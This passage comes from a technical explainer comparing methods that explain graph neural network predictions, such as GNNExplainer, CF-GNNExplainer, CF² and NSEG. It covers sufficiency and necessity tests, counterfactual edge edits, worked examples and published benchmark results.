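and the faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either of them is zero. (Other researchers compute sufficiency and necessity differently, and a later section compares the scores.)

For the earlier classifier that outputs "yes" if the graph has any edge, a single edge is a trivial explanation of its output on a graph with several. As long as that edge stays, no change to the rest of the graph changes the label, so s = 0 and Suf = 1. But if that edge is deleted, the other edges keep the label at "yes", so n = 0 and Nec = 0. The faithfulness score is therefore zero. To score above zero, the explanation would have to include every edge in the graph.

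The explanation is correct despite the zero, because the rule is an OR over all the edges and any one of them is enough for the "yes".

According to the paper, an explanation gets the highest sufficiency score exactly when it contains at least one prime implicant explanation. Its necessity score is above zero exactly when it shares at least one edge with every prime implicant explanation. This second condition is the hitting-set duality again, so a small explanation cannot meet both conditions when the prediction has many separate prime implicant explanations.

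### How large prime implicant explanations get

Robust sufficiency can require many edges. For the classifier that checks every node, a prime implicant explanation of a "yes" must include at least one edge at every node. Each edge has only two endpoints, so the explanation for a graph with 30 nodes needs at least 15 edges.

Counting rules are just as awkward to explain this way. One of the paper's artificial tasks is to decide whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. In a graph with 40 red nodes and 35 blue ones, keeping one red node is enough to preserve the "yes". A prime implicant explanation needs 35 red nodes, because the "yes" must hold even after restoring all 35 blue ones. That explanation is correct, but "there are at least as many red nodes as blue" is far easier to understand than a drawing of 35 nodes.

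*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) reports explanation sizes for Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), a GNN that has no nonlinear steps between its layers, so a node's score for each class is a sum. The explanations consist of node features, not edges. In a citation network, for example, an explanation lists words that occur in the paper being classified or in papers up to two citations away.

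Because the score is a sum, the worst case occurs when every word that counts against the predicted class returns and no word that counts for it does, so there is no need to try every combination. Suppose five words contribute +5, +3, +2, −2 and −2 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival. Keeping just the +2 word preserves the prediction, but restoring both negative words lowers the lead to −2. The prime implicant explanations are the +5 word alone, and the +3 and +2 words together, because each keeps a lead of 1 in the worst case.

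Cavalcante and Rocha start with all the words, try dropping each one in turn, and leave it out if the prediction still holds in the worst case. This was computationally practical on four datasets, three of them citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed). The table shows how many node-feature pairs the explanations contained.

| Dataset | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 2 | 4.0 | 31 |
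| Cora | 32 | 67.4 | 2,426 |
| Citeseer | 35 | 61.7 | 1,238 |
| PubMed | 292 | 629.2 | 45,288 |

Few people would read a list of 292 words to understand one prediction, let alone 45,288. Shorter explanations may exist, because the method guarantees minimal sets but not the smallest ones. In the five-word example, if it tried dropping the +5 word first, it would succeed and end up with two words instead of one. The word counts also don't convert directly into edge counts, because a paper can contribute many words through a single citation. But they suggest that the compact explanations seen in motif benchmarks are not typical of networks that add up many weak pieces of evidence.

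For most GNNs the score is not a plain sum, and there is no comparable shortcut for finding the worst case. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that aiming for prime implicant explanations in every task would be a mistake, and propose handling rules that don't suit a subgraph separately. Their Dual-Channel GNN combines a self-explainable GNN with a simple linear rule over the node features, and learns which to use. On the red-and-blue task, it used only the linear rule and classified essentially every test graph correctly. Switching that rule off reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. On a task that required both a ring and at least two red nodes, it used both parts. The subgraph then only has to represent the ring, for which the trivial and prime implicant explanations are the same.

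### An unchanged label or an unchanged output

A prediction has so far counted as preserved if its label stays the same. A GNN also outputs a probability for each label, and requiring those probabilities to stay the same leads to a much more negative result. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the complement affects the output. It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation affects the output, and strictly faithful if it is both.

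The theorem concerns injective GNNs, which give different outputs for different inputs. Injectivity is useful because it helps a network distinguish between graphs. But it also means that, if changes can only remove parts of the input, there is exactly one strictly faithful explanation. This is the entire L-hop neighbourhood when a network with L layers classifies a node, and the whole graph when it classifies a graph.

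The proof follows almost directly from the definition. If an explanation leaves out any part of the graph that can send messages to the prediction, altering that part changes the output by injectivity, even if only slightly, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. If the explanation includes everything that can influence the prediction, any change to it changes the output, while changes elsewhere have no effect.

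Such an explanation is useless because it does not depend on what the network has learned. If one injective network classified a molecule by toxicity and another classified it by solubility, the strictly faithful explanation of each prediction would be the whole molecule.

Self-explainable GNNs can, in principle, be exceptions to the theorem. Suppose the extractor picks the same subgraph R however we alter the rest of the graph, and an injective classifier receives information only from R. Then changes outside R never affect the prediction and changes inside it always do, so R is strictly faithful even if it is small. Restricting the classifier to the extracted subgraph is not enough on its own, because a change outside R can lead the extractor to pick a different subgraph, which can change the prediction. The popular designs examined in the paper did not even fully block information from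 outside R.

The theorem is compatible with small prime implicant explanations because it concerns changes in the predicted probabilities, while a prime implicant explanation only has to preserve the predicted label. Suppose the three-node network with its threshold at 0.5 converts its totals into probabilities of "yes": 0.92 with both edges, 0.62 with either edge alone and 0.38 with neither. It outputs "yes" when the probability is above 0.5. The edge A–B is a prime implicant explanation, since the label is "yes" with or without B–C. It is not strictly sufficient, because deleting B–C lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.62. Only the full graph keeps it at 0.92. (This network is not injective, as either edge alone gives the same total, but the effect is the same.) Azzolin and colleagues note that a change in confidence does not always change the most likely class, so their argument does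 not apply to measures that register only a change of class.

They also reply to the objection that nobody needs strict faithfulness. They write that anyone who accepts explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the full neighbourhood can get more informative ones. Deciding what counts as faithful enough is difficult. In the three-node network, a user who accepts a change in probability of up to a third can keep either edge alone, while one who accepts only a tenth must keep both.

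In a prime implicant explanation, a set of edges is sufficient if restoring other edges cannot push the predicted probability below the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probability may fall from 0.92 to 0.51. That is reasonable if someone will act only on the label, for instance by rejecting every compound that the network classifies as mutagenic. A chemist who ranks compounds by their predicted probability would care about such a drop and should set a numerical limit on it instead, although this makes the explanation larger.

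## How do explainers search for edges to keep or edges to remove?

A 30-edge graph has 2^30 subsets of edges, or about 1.07 billion. At a thousand network runs per second, testing them all would take about 12 days for a single prediction. Node classification can involve far larger graphs. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 1,106 edges in the part of BA-Shapes that can influence one node, and the number of subsets of that many edges has more than 300 digits.

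Trying small sets first helps when a small set is enough. The 30-edge graph has 30 single edges, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which a computer can test in seconds. But the nitro-on-benzene structure has nine edges, and the graph has over 14 million sets of that size.

Verma and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is NP-hard in the worst case, but many graphs are easy, such as the molecules where deleting one bond was enough. A bad case for a search for edges to keep would be a network that outputs "yes" for the full graph and for one particular set of nine edges, and "no" for every other subset. An explainer that only runs the network and reads off the class has nothing to guide it toward that set, so it may have to test millions of others first. Trained networks are usually easier to search because their predicted probabilities change as edges are added or removed. Most explainers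 use those changes to guide the search, but they don't guarantee finding the smallest set.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for edges to keep. Ying and colleagues state its goal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If Y is the network's prediction and R the subgraph, the goal is

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = R), \qquad |R| \le K$$

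where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and K is a size limit that the user sets. The network is already trained, so H(Y) is constant, and the best R is the one that leaves the network least uncertain.

Minimizing entropy does not require the prediction to stay the same. A subgraph that gives "non-mutagenic" a probability of 95% has the same entropy as one that gives "mutagenic" a probability of 95%. For users who want to know why the network predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with −log p, where p is the probability of that class when the network receives only the subgraph. This quantity is small only if the class still has a high probability.

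The search then replaces the choice between keeping and deleting with a sliding scale:

1. Each edge e gets a parameter, which a sigmoid function squashes into a weight m_e between 0 and 1. These weights are the soft mask.
2. The network runs on the graph with every edge multiplied by its weight, and the explainer computes −log p.
3. The explainer adds a penalty for the sum of the weights, which favours small explanations, and another for the entropy of each weight, which is highest at 0.5 and so pushes weights towards 0 or 1.
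4. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the total, and the process repeats, for 100 to 300 rounds in the original experiments.
5. A threshold removes the edges with low weights.

Each weight can be interpreted as the probability that its edge belongs to the explanation, in which case the network receives an average of many possible subgraphs instead of a single one. The mathematical argument for using this average assumes that the function is convex (bowl-shaped), which a neural network is not. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experience that the search often finds good explanations anyway.

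To extract the final subgraph, these explainers find the highest threshold that still leaves an explanation of at least the chosen size. They then keep only the connected piece that contains the node being explained, or the largest piece when the network classifies a whole graph. In a molecule with two separate toxic groups, this step can discard one of them. The explainers return the remaining subgraph without running the network on it.

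### A soft mask can preserve a prediction that the thresholded graph loses

The three-node network A–B–C shows how this can go wrong. With its threshold at 2, it outputs "yes" only if both edges are present. Suppose a soft mask gives A–B a weight of 0.45 and B–C a weight of 1, and each message is multiplied by the weight of its edge:

| Node | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
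| B | 2 | 1.45 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.45 |

The total is 2.10, so the prediction is still "yes". Keeping only the edges with weights above 0.5 leaves just B–C, so the total falls to 1 and the prediction becomes "no". The "yes" prediction depended on the partial message along A–B, which has a weight of 0.45, but an edge in a real graph is either present or absent.

The size penalty favors such masks, because these weights add up to 1.45 and the full graph's add up to 2. The entropy penalty discourages them, because it is highest at 0.5 and 0.45 is close to that. Which penalty has more effect depends on the coefficients the user chooses. Many edges with small weights cause a similar problem. Twenty edges at 0.1 can together carry as much signal as two whole edges, but a threshold removes all twenty.

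Testing whether the thresholded graph is sufficient to preserve the prediction takes one extra run of the network on that graph. Without this test, a user knows only that the soft mask preserves the prediction.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which keeps the same objective but trains one small neural network to produce masks for many graphs. The network computes a score, ω, for each edge from the GNN's vectors for the edge's two endpoints. When the GNN classifies a node, the network also uses that node's vector, because an edge can matter for one node but not for another.

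During training, a random draw converts each score into a weight:

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature setting. For an edge with ω = 1, draws of ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 give weights of 0.73 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same draws give weights of more than 0.99 and about 0.02. At a low temperature, the explainer therefore trains on graphs whose edges are almost entirely present or absent, while gradients can still pass through the formula. This should narrow the gap between soft and hard masks, but the final explanation still consists of the k top-scoring edges, and the user chooses k.

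Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph in one pass over its edges, and Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. They also report up to 24.7% better accuracy, but they measured accuracy as agreement with planted or annotated structures, which is a test of plausibility.

Because PGExplainer scores all edges with one shared network, it gives the same score to edges whose nodes have the same GNN vectors. This happens, for example, with the matching bonds of two nitro groups in symmetrical positions on a molecule. If either group is enough for the prediction, the smallest set of edges to keep would include only one of them, but PGExplainer cannot rank one above the other. GNNExplainer can, because it has a separate parameter for each edge.

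### SubgraphX

Both of these methods score edges and then assemble a subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which instead searches subgraphs directly using Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with that node's edges, until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece.

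SubgraphX repeats this descent 20 times. It favours rarely tried removals in early descents and removals that led to high-scoring subgraphs in later ones. To save time, it considers removing only the 12 nodes with the fewest or the most neighbours at each step. It returns the highest-scoring small subgraph it has found, which is always connected.

SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. It treats the candidate as one player and each nearby node as another. It picks a random group of the other players, compares the predicted probability with and without the candidate, and averages the difference over 100 such groups. Absent nodes stay in the graph with their features set to zero.

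This score mixes the two tests and can conceal the difference between them. When the random group is empty, the comparison measures what the candidate achieves alone, which is close to sufficiency. When the group includes everyone else, it measures what is lost without the candidate, which is close to necessity. If we apply the same formula to edges, edge a has a Shapley value of 1/2 under both the rule "a AND b" and the rule "a OR b", because it changes the answer only when b is present under AND and only when b is absent under OR. Yet keeping a alone preserves the "yes" only under OR, and deleting a alone changes it only under AND.

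Yuan and colleagues timed the three methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each:

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Drop in probability when the explanation is removed |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

At these speeds, PGExplainer makes up for its training time after about 23 molecules. SubgraphX is the slowest, even though it uses random sampling to estimate Shapley values; computing them without sampling took more than ten hours. Removing SubgraphX's explanations also changed the prediction far more than removing those of the other methods. However, this comparison favours SubgraphX because its score partly rewards subgraphs whose removal lowers the prediction, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimise only for the prediction when the explanation is kept.

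### CF-GNNExplainer

CF-GNNExplainer searches for edges to remove. Lucic and colleagues designed it for node classification, though others have since applied it to whole graphs. Like GNNExplainer, it has an adjustable number for each edge, but it converts these numbers into a hard mask at every step, keeping an edge if the sigmoid of its number is at least 0.5 and removing it otherwise. All the numbers start at 1, for which the sigmoid is 0.73, so the search begins with every edge in place.

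The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\, L_{\text{dist}}, \qquad L_{\text{pred}} = \begin{cases} \log p & \text{if the class is unchanged} \\ 0 & \text{if it has changed} \end{cases}$$

Here p is the probability of the original class on the edited graph, L_dist is the number of deleted edges, and β sets the balance between the two (0.5 in the experiments). While the predicted class is unchanged, the search reduces the loss by reducing p, so it moves towards deleting the edges that support the prediction. Once the class changes, only the L_dist term is left, so the search moves towards restoring edges.

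At each of up to 500 steps, the method runs the original network on the hard-masked graph. It saves that graph if the predicted class has changed and the graph has no more deleted edges than the best result so far. After the final step, it returns the last graph saved.

The search needs this record because the loss alone would not select a counterfactual. With two classes, p is near 0.5 just before the predicted class changes, so L_pred jumps from log p ≈ −0.69 to 0 at the boundary and the loss increases. The gradient brings the search to the boundary, but the lowest loss may belong to a graph that still gets the original prediction.

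Every explanation that CF-GNNExplainer returns passes the necessity test, because the method runs that test before returning it. But the explanation may not be the smallest possible, and sometimes the method finds none. In the original experiments, it changed the prediction for 79% of nodes in Tree-Cycles and 61% in BA-Shapes, deleting an average of 2.1 and 2.4 edges respectively. Repeated random deletion changed the prediction for every node in both datasets, although it removed an average of 503 edges in BA-Shapes. Since a working set of deletions existed for every node, CF-GNNExplainer's failures were due to its search.

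### What changes when the objective is reversed

GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer use almost the same machinery with opposite signs. The table compares them, with p again the probability of the original class.

| | GNNExplainer | CF-GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction term to minimise | −log p | log p, until the class changes |
| Penalty grows with | edges kept | edges deleted |
| Graphs it favours | nearly empty | nearly complete |
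| Run on the hard-masked graph | not part of the procedure | at every step |
| Size of the explanation | set by the user | found by the search |

Reversing the penalty matters as much as reversing the prediction term, because the penalty determines whether the search ends with a fragment of the graph or with a graph close to the original.

Deleting the edges that GNNExplainer ranks highest often leaves the prediction unchanged. When Lucic and colleagues deleted the six highest-ranked edges for each node in BA-Shapes, 82% of the predictions stayed the same. They point out that GNNExplainer was never meant to find edges whose removal changes a prediction.

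### Adding edges

Some counterfactuals require adding an edge because deletion cannot change the prediction, as with the yellow node that was one edge short of its pattern. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a network that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the network rejects her. One new connection would reverse the decision.

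The mask in CF-GNNExplainer cannot add a missing edge. It multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of joined nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and any multiple of 0 is still 0. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) shows that the gradient for a missing edge is zero for the same reason, which gives the search no indication that adding the edge would help. The paper's method, XPlore, replaces the matrix entries with adjustable numbers, one for each pair of nodes. Each number starts near 1 if the edge exists and near 0 if it does not, and gradient descent can raise or lower it. A molecule with 25 atoms and 25 bonds then has 300 adjustable numbers instead of 25.

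XPlore can also change node features, which accounts for part of its headline results, so a version restricted to edges gives a cleaner comparison with CF-GNNExplainer. In this comparison, the benefit of adding edges varies widely by task. In an artificial task of telling trees from graphs with cycles, the share of predictions changed rose from 50% to nearly 100%, which makes sense because deletion can break a cycle but cannot create one. The share rose from 10% to 46% on the molecules of the MUTAG dataset, but only from 16% to 17% on a set of protein graphs.

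Allowing additions also enlarges the search. Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers, has about 3.7 million pairs of papers but only 5,429 citations. ATEX-CF narrows the search by taking candidates from an adversarial attack, a method designed to make a network mispredict using a few well-chosen edges. It gives each candidate edit a number between −1 and 1, where values above 0.5 mean "add" and values below −0.5 mean "delete", and applies only the strongest few. Its loss also penalises abrupt changes in how many neighbours a node has and how densely those neighbours connect to each other. After the search, it undoes the least important edits one at a time, as long as the prediction stays changed.

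In one of the paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested how much adding edges helps. They limited the method's edits on Cora to a total of 20, counting each deletion as 1 and varying how much each addition counted. When an addition counted as 1, the method changed 70% of the predictions, using 0.8 additions and 1.0 deletions on average. When an addition counted as 21, the method could not add any edges and changed only 42%. It still changed 69% when an addition counted as 15, presumably because one addition was often enough.

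### A comparison from September 2026

Many of the newer methods had been compared mainly with explainers that only delete edges. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) compared six explainers on seven graph-classification and four node-classification datasets. Their graph-classification tests also included a brute-force baseline that tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until one changes the prediction or time runs out. A molecule with 24 atoms and 25 bonds has about 10 million such combinations.

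The table gives their results on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. Tan and colleagues' method, CF², only deletes edges, while the others can also add them. Minimality is the share of subsets of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged, so a score of 1 means every edit was needed.

| Method | Predictions changed | Edits | Minimality | Seconds per molecule |
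|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 65% | 1.6 | 1.00 | 43.4 |
| CF² | 22% | 2.1 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| RSGG-CE | 34% | 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| GIST | 38% | 28.0 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.5 | 0.73 | 6.9 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 16.8 | 0.67 | 11.4 |

RSGG-CE, GIST and D4Explainer adapt techniques from image generation, while GCFExplainer looks for counterfactuals that apply to many graphs at once. GCFExplainer changed every prediction, but it needed about 17 edits to molecules that average 25 bonds, and GIST needed more edits than the average molecule has bonds. Making that many edits is closer to replacing the molecule than to explaining its prediction.

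Brute-force search showed that small changes could alter the prediction for at least 65% of the molecules, while RSGG-CE and GIST found a change of any size for fewer than 40%. But brute force is slow, and it changed only 44% of predictions on a set of tweets, partly because it ran out of time. It also ignores chemistry, so many of its edited molecules could not exist.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, which shares three authors with the study, describes a method that the study did not include. The method runs SubgraphX and deletes edges from the subgraph it returns. A second network, trained to predict missing links, then proposes additions typical of the desired class. The paper reports that the method changes 81% of predictions on BBBP with three edits on average, the best balance of success and size among the learned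 methods. The method takes about 6 seconds per molecule, plus 55 for SubgraphX.

Simple deletion did well in node classification. Villia and colleagues found that CF-GNNExplainer changed every prediction on BA-Shapes, Cora and the citation network PubMed, with an average of one to three deletions. On Tree-Cycles it changed only 39% of predictions, while D4Explainer, which can add edges, changed all of them. CF-GNNExplainer's developers had reported 61% on BA-Shapes and 79% on Tree-Cycles. Each team trained its own networks, and the results differ so much that a success rate from one paper is a weak guide to how an explainer will perform on another network.

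### What an added edge means

If deleting an existing edge changes the prediction, the network's output depended on that edge. An added edge carried no messages in the original graph, so if adding it changes the prediction, the original output depended on the edge being absent. Added edges cannot belong to the explanation R or its complement C, since both contain only edges from the original graph.

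The particular edge an explainer returns may also be arbitrary. The dataset in the loan example has 1,000 people, so Alice could bring her total to four by connecting to any of 996 others. An explainer might return a link to one specific person, perhaps because that link looks plausible. This doesn't mean that the person matters, because the prediction depends on the number of connections.

When a counterfactual both adds and deletes edges, even the deletions are harder to interpret. Suppose a network changes its prediction only if one edge is deleted and another is added. The deleted edge is part of a valid counterfactual, but it fails the necessity test because deleting it alone leaves the prediction unchanged.

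Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that the edges an attacker would add closely resemble, in structure or in the network's internal representation, the subgraph that a deletion-based explanation picks out. If so, additions might at least help locate the relevant part of the graph. The comparative study gives some reason to doubt this, because only about 30% of the edits made by RSGG-CE and GIST touched the planted pattern that determines the class in its artificial graphs. Those methods choose their edits differently from ATEX-CF, so the hypothesis may still hold for edges that come from attacks. Even then, an added edge would not be a cause of the original prediction just because it resembles an important part of the graph.

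## Can one set of edges pass both tests?

One set of edges can usually pass both tests, because the whole graph usually does. It passes the sufficiency test by definition, and it passes the necessity test whenever the network gives a different prediction for the same nodes with no edges. Since the whole graph explains nothing, explainers that combine the tests look for the smallest set that passes both:

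$$R_{\text{both}} = \arg\min_{R \subseteq G} |R| \ \text{ such that } f(R) = f(G) \ \text{ and } f(G \setminus R) \neq f(G)$$

The smallest set of edges that passes both tests is {a, b} whether the rule is "a AND b" or "a OR b", so it does not distinguish the two rules. The smallest sufficient set does, because it has two edges under AND and one under OR.

A smaller set of edges can pass both tests even when the full set fails. When the three-node network classifies node B, for example, deleting both edges leaves the prediction at "no", so the full set fails, but the edge B–C alone passes both tests.

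There may also be no set that passes both tests. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for an even number of edges and "no" for an odd number, and the graph has two edges. R and its complement then both have an even number of edges or both have an odd number. The network therefore gives the same answer for both, but passing the two tests requires different answers.

### How CF² combines the tests

Tan and colleagues developed CF², short for counterfactual and factual reasoning, to search for a set that passes both tests. Their motivating example is a mutagenic molecule. A search for edges to keep finds the nitro-on-benzene structure but also includes bonds from other rings. A search for edges to remove finds only three bonds. Removing them breaks the structure, but they are only part of it. Tan and colleagues hope a joint search will return exactly the structure.

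Let p(S) be the probability of the original class when the network receives only the edges in S, and q(S) the highest probability of any other class. CF² minimises the size of R under two constraints:

$$p(R) > q(R), \qquad p(C) < q(C)$$

The first constraint is the sufficiency test and the second is the necessity test. Gradient descent cannot handle yes-or-no constraints or a count of edges, so CF² uses a soft mask M. An edge with weight m in the explanation has weight 1 − m in the complement. Each constraint becomes a penalty:

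$$L_f = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + q(M) - p(M)\big), \qquad L_c = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + p(1-M) - q(1-M)\big)$$

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_e m_e + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big)$$

The margin γ is 0.5. With two classes, q is 1 − p, so L_f is zero when the explanation gives the original class a probability of at least 75%, and L_c is zero when the complement gives it at most 25%. If the explanation gives it 90% and the complement gives it 60%, L_f is 0 and L_c is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7.

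The weight α sets the balance between the tests. When α is 1, the search uses only the sufficiency test, and when α is 0, only the necessity test. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.6. On BA-Shapes and Mutag0, every intermediate value they tried worked better than either extreme.

The other weight, λ, sets how much the two tests count relative to the size of the explanation. It ranges from 20 to 1,000 across the paper's datasets. At 1,000, an extra edge is worth including if it improves a failing probability by a fraction of a percentage point. Once both margins are met, the penalties are zero and only the size term is left, so the search drops edges until a margin is about to fail.

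The joint loss also discourages masks full of intermediate weights. If every weight were 0.5, the explanation and the complement would be the same graph, and the model cannot give a class a probability of both at least 75% and at most 25% on the same graph. But individual edges can still end up with intermediate weights, so, as with GNNExplainer, the thresholded graphs may fail tests that the soft versions passed.

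### PS, PN and their harmonic mean

To score an explainer, Tan and colleagues run both tests on the final explanations for N graphs or nodes:

$$PS = \frac{\#\{i : f(R_i) = f(G_i)\}}{N}, \qquad PN = \frac{\#\{i : f(G_i \setminus R_i) \neq f(G_i)\}}{N}, \qquad F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

F_NS is the harmonic mean of PN and PS, so it is low if either one is low. A PN of 96% and a PS of 7% have an ordinary mean of 52% but a harmonic mean of about 14%.

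None of these numbers is the share of explanations that pass both tests, because different explanations may pass each one. On BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer had a PN of 72% and a PS of 46%. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% and at most 46% of its explanations passed both tests. The harmonic mean of PN and PS, 56%, is above that range.

The names PN and PS stand for "probability of necessity" and "probability of sufficiency", which Tan and colleagues take from the causal theory of Judea Pearl. His quantities have a different meaning. Suppose the cause is a nitro group and the outcome is a "mutagenic" prediction:

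- Pearl's probability of necessity concerns molecules that have the group and get the prediction. It is the probability that they would lose the prediction without the group.
- Pearl's probability of sufficiency concerns molecules that lack the group and do not get the prediction. It is the probability that they would get it if they had the group.

Tan and colleagues' PN resembles the first of these, except that the "cause" is each molecule's own explanation. Their PS is further from Pearl's. They compute it by taking molecules that already have the prediction and deleting everything outside the explanation, while Pearl's version would add the nitro group to other molecules and leave the rest of each molecule in place. A high PS therefore doesn't show that the explanation would produce the prediction in a new molecule.

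### The 2022 results

The table gives Tan and colleagues' results on Mutag0, the filtered set in which the nitro-on-benzene structure coincides with the label. Precision is the share of the explanation's edges that belong to the annotated structure, and recall is the share of the structure's edges that the explanation includes. The explainer Gem trains a neural network to generate explanations.

| Method | PN | PS | Harmonic mean | Edges | Precision | Recall |
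|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.79% | 97.44% | 82.67% | 15 | 59.71% | 85.17% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.26% | 7.48% | 13.88% | 7.72 | 66.09% | 39.46% |
| Gem | 83.01% | 76.42% | 79.58% | 15 | 63.12% | 47.11% |
| CF² | 97.44% | 100% | 98.70% | 14.95 | 65.28% | 88.59% |

GNNExplainer did well on sufficiency and CF-GNNExplainer did well on necessity, which are the properties they respectively search for. Every CF² explanation passed the sufficiency test, and 97.44% also passed the necessity test.

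Molecules in Mutag0 average 32.5 bonds, so CF² kept almost half of each one, and about a third of the bonds it kept were outside the annotated structure. If the network responded only to the complete structure, the structure's nine bonds would pass both tests on their own. So either CF² returned bonds it could have left out, or the network also uses other parts of the molecule. Size alone does not explain CF²'s lead, because GNNExplainer also kept 15 bonds, and deleting them changed far fewer predictions.

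As expected, CF-GNNExplainer had higher precision than GNNExplainer on all three annotated datasets, and GNNExplainer had higher recall. On Tree-Cycles, for example, CF-GNNExplainer had 87% precision and 47% recall, while GNNExplainer had 68% for both. Part of the gap in recall is because CF-GNNExplainer returned an average of 3.4 edges for a six-edge ring.

CF² had the best harmonic mean on every dataset, but one of its leads is smaller than the paper reports. In one experiment, the methods selected node features instead of edges on the CiteSeer citation network. The paper gives GNNExplainer a PN of 71.64%, a PS of 99.50% and a harmonic mean of 72.79%. If the first two numbers are right, the third should be

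$$\frac{2 \times 71.64 \times 99.50}{71.64 + 99.50} = 83.30$$

This moves GNNExplainer from last place to second, just behind CF² at 83.60%. The paper's headline average improvement over the best competing method falls from 13.57% to about 13.1%.

CF² has done less well in later studies. It did poorly on the blood–brain barrier molecules in the September 2026 comparison described earlier, though Villia and colleagues concluded that none of the explainers they tested was consistently best.

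### NSEG

Cai and colleagues object that CF² leaves the balance between necessity and sufficiency to the user's choice of α. Their method, NSEG (Necessary and Sufficient Explanation for GNNs), aims to maximise a single quantity from Pearl's theory, the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

$$PNS(R) = P\big(\text{prediction occurs with } R \ \text{ and does not occur without } R\big)$$

Here "with R" means that the network receives exactly the edges in R, and "without R" means that it receives some other subset of the graph. The network gives a probability for each case separately, and these do not determine how often both halves of the condition hold together. Cai and colleagues therefore use a lower bound:

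$$PNS(R) \ \ge\ \max\big(0,\ P(\text{occurs with } R) + P(\text{does not occur without } R) - 1\big)$$

By the same reasoning as in the BA-Shapes example above, if the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, PNS is between 0.5 and 0.6. It is exactly 0.5 if there are no cases where the prediction would occur without R but not with it.

When the network's own probabilities go into this formula, the bound becomes p(R) minus the average of p over the other subsets, or zero if that is negative. Cai and colleagues suggest giving all the other subsets equal weight when there is no reason to favour any of them. But this makes the necessity half irrelevant. If there are n subsets in total and their probabilities add up to T, the bound (where it is above zero) is

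$$p(R) - \frac{T - p(R)}{n-1} = \frac{n\,p(R) - T}{n-1}$$

Since n and T are the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest p(R) also has the highest bound, so the objective reduces to sufficiency.

In practice, NSEG gives each edge its complement weight, 1 − m, plus a random number, so it samples noisy versions of the complement rather than all subsets equally. Necessity therefore does affect the search, and the method is closer to CF² than its theory suggests. The main differences are that NSEG averages over several noisy complements, while CF² uses one exact complement, and that NSEG has no α. The user still has to set NSEG's penalties for size and for intermediate weights.

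Cai and colleagues also tested versions that optimise only necessity or only sufficiency. Their proof for these versions wrongly concludes that Pearl's probability of necessity is at least as high as the overall probability that the prediction would not occur without R. Suppose that half of all cases have both R and the prediction, and would keep the prediction without R, while the other half would not get the prediction without R. The overall probability is then 50%, but Pearl's probability of necessity is zero. The error does not affect the bound that the full method uses.

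For explanations with a hard threshold, the paper's scores are equivalent to PN, PS and their harmonic mean, under different names. The table shows the harmonic mean on three artificial datasets, then the overlap with the planted pattern. Tree-Grid is like Tree-Cycles but has three-by-three grids instead of rings. To measure overlap, Cai and colleagues took as many top-ranked edges as the pattern contains and counted how many were in the pattern.

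| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSEG | 86.9% / 88.6% | 39.3% / 80.2% | 99.6% / 75.4% |
| CF² | 43.7% / 80.3% | 43.0% / 71.6% | 48.8% / 69.7% |
| PGExplainer | 40.4% / 83.7% | 23.5% / 83.3% | 60.2% / 61.2% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 33.2% / 74.3% | 46.0% / 77.0% | 31.7% / 74.8% |

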